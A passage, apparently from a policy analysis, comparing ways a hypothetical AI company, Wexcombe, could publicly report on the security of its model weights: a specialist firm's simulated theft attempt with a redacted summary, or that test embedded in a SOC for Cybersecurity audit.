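Wexcombe could also hire a specialist security firm and publish a summary of the firm's confidential findings. Brundage and colleagues supported a similar arrangement, in which boards and sometimes regulators receive the full report and the public gets a shortened or redacted version. The firm might spend six weeks trying to steal a dummy file that resembled Kestrel. In a two-page summary, Wexcombe could state which attackers the firm imitated, which systems it was allowed to attack, whether it got the file, and how many serious weaknesses remained.

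Such a summary would answer the public's question about theft more directly than an opinion on a whole cybersecurity program. But if the specialists tested in October, they might find the new approval rule working well and never mention the theft in May. No standard would require the summary to cover past incidents, board oversight or the weeks before and after the test, and Wexcombe might negotiate its wording.

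The specialist test could instead form part of the SOC for Cybersecurity examination. The auditor would use the attempted theft as evidence, along with a year's records of who had copied weights and who had approved it. Wexcombe could publish the summary beside the auditor's report, and both would state the same attacker and use the same scope map. Readers would then have the result of a realistic attack and an account of the whole year, and the auditor would be responsible for checking that the description left out nothing material.
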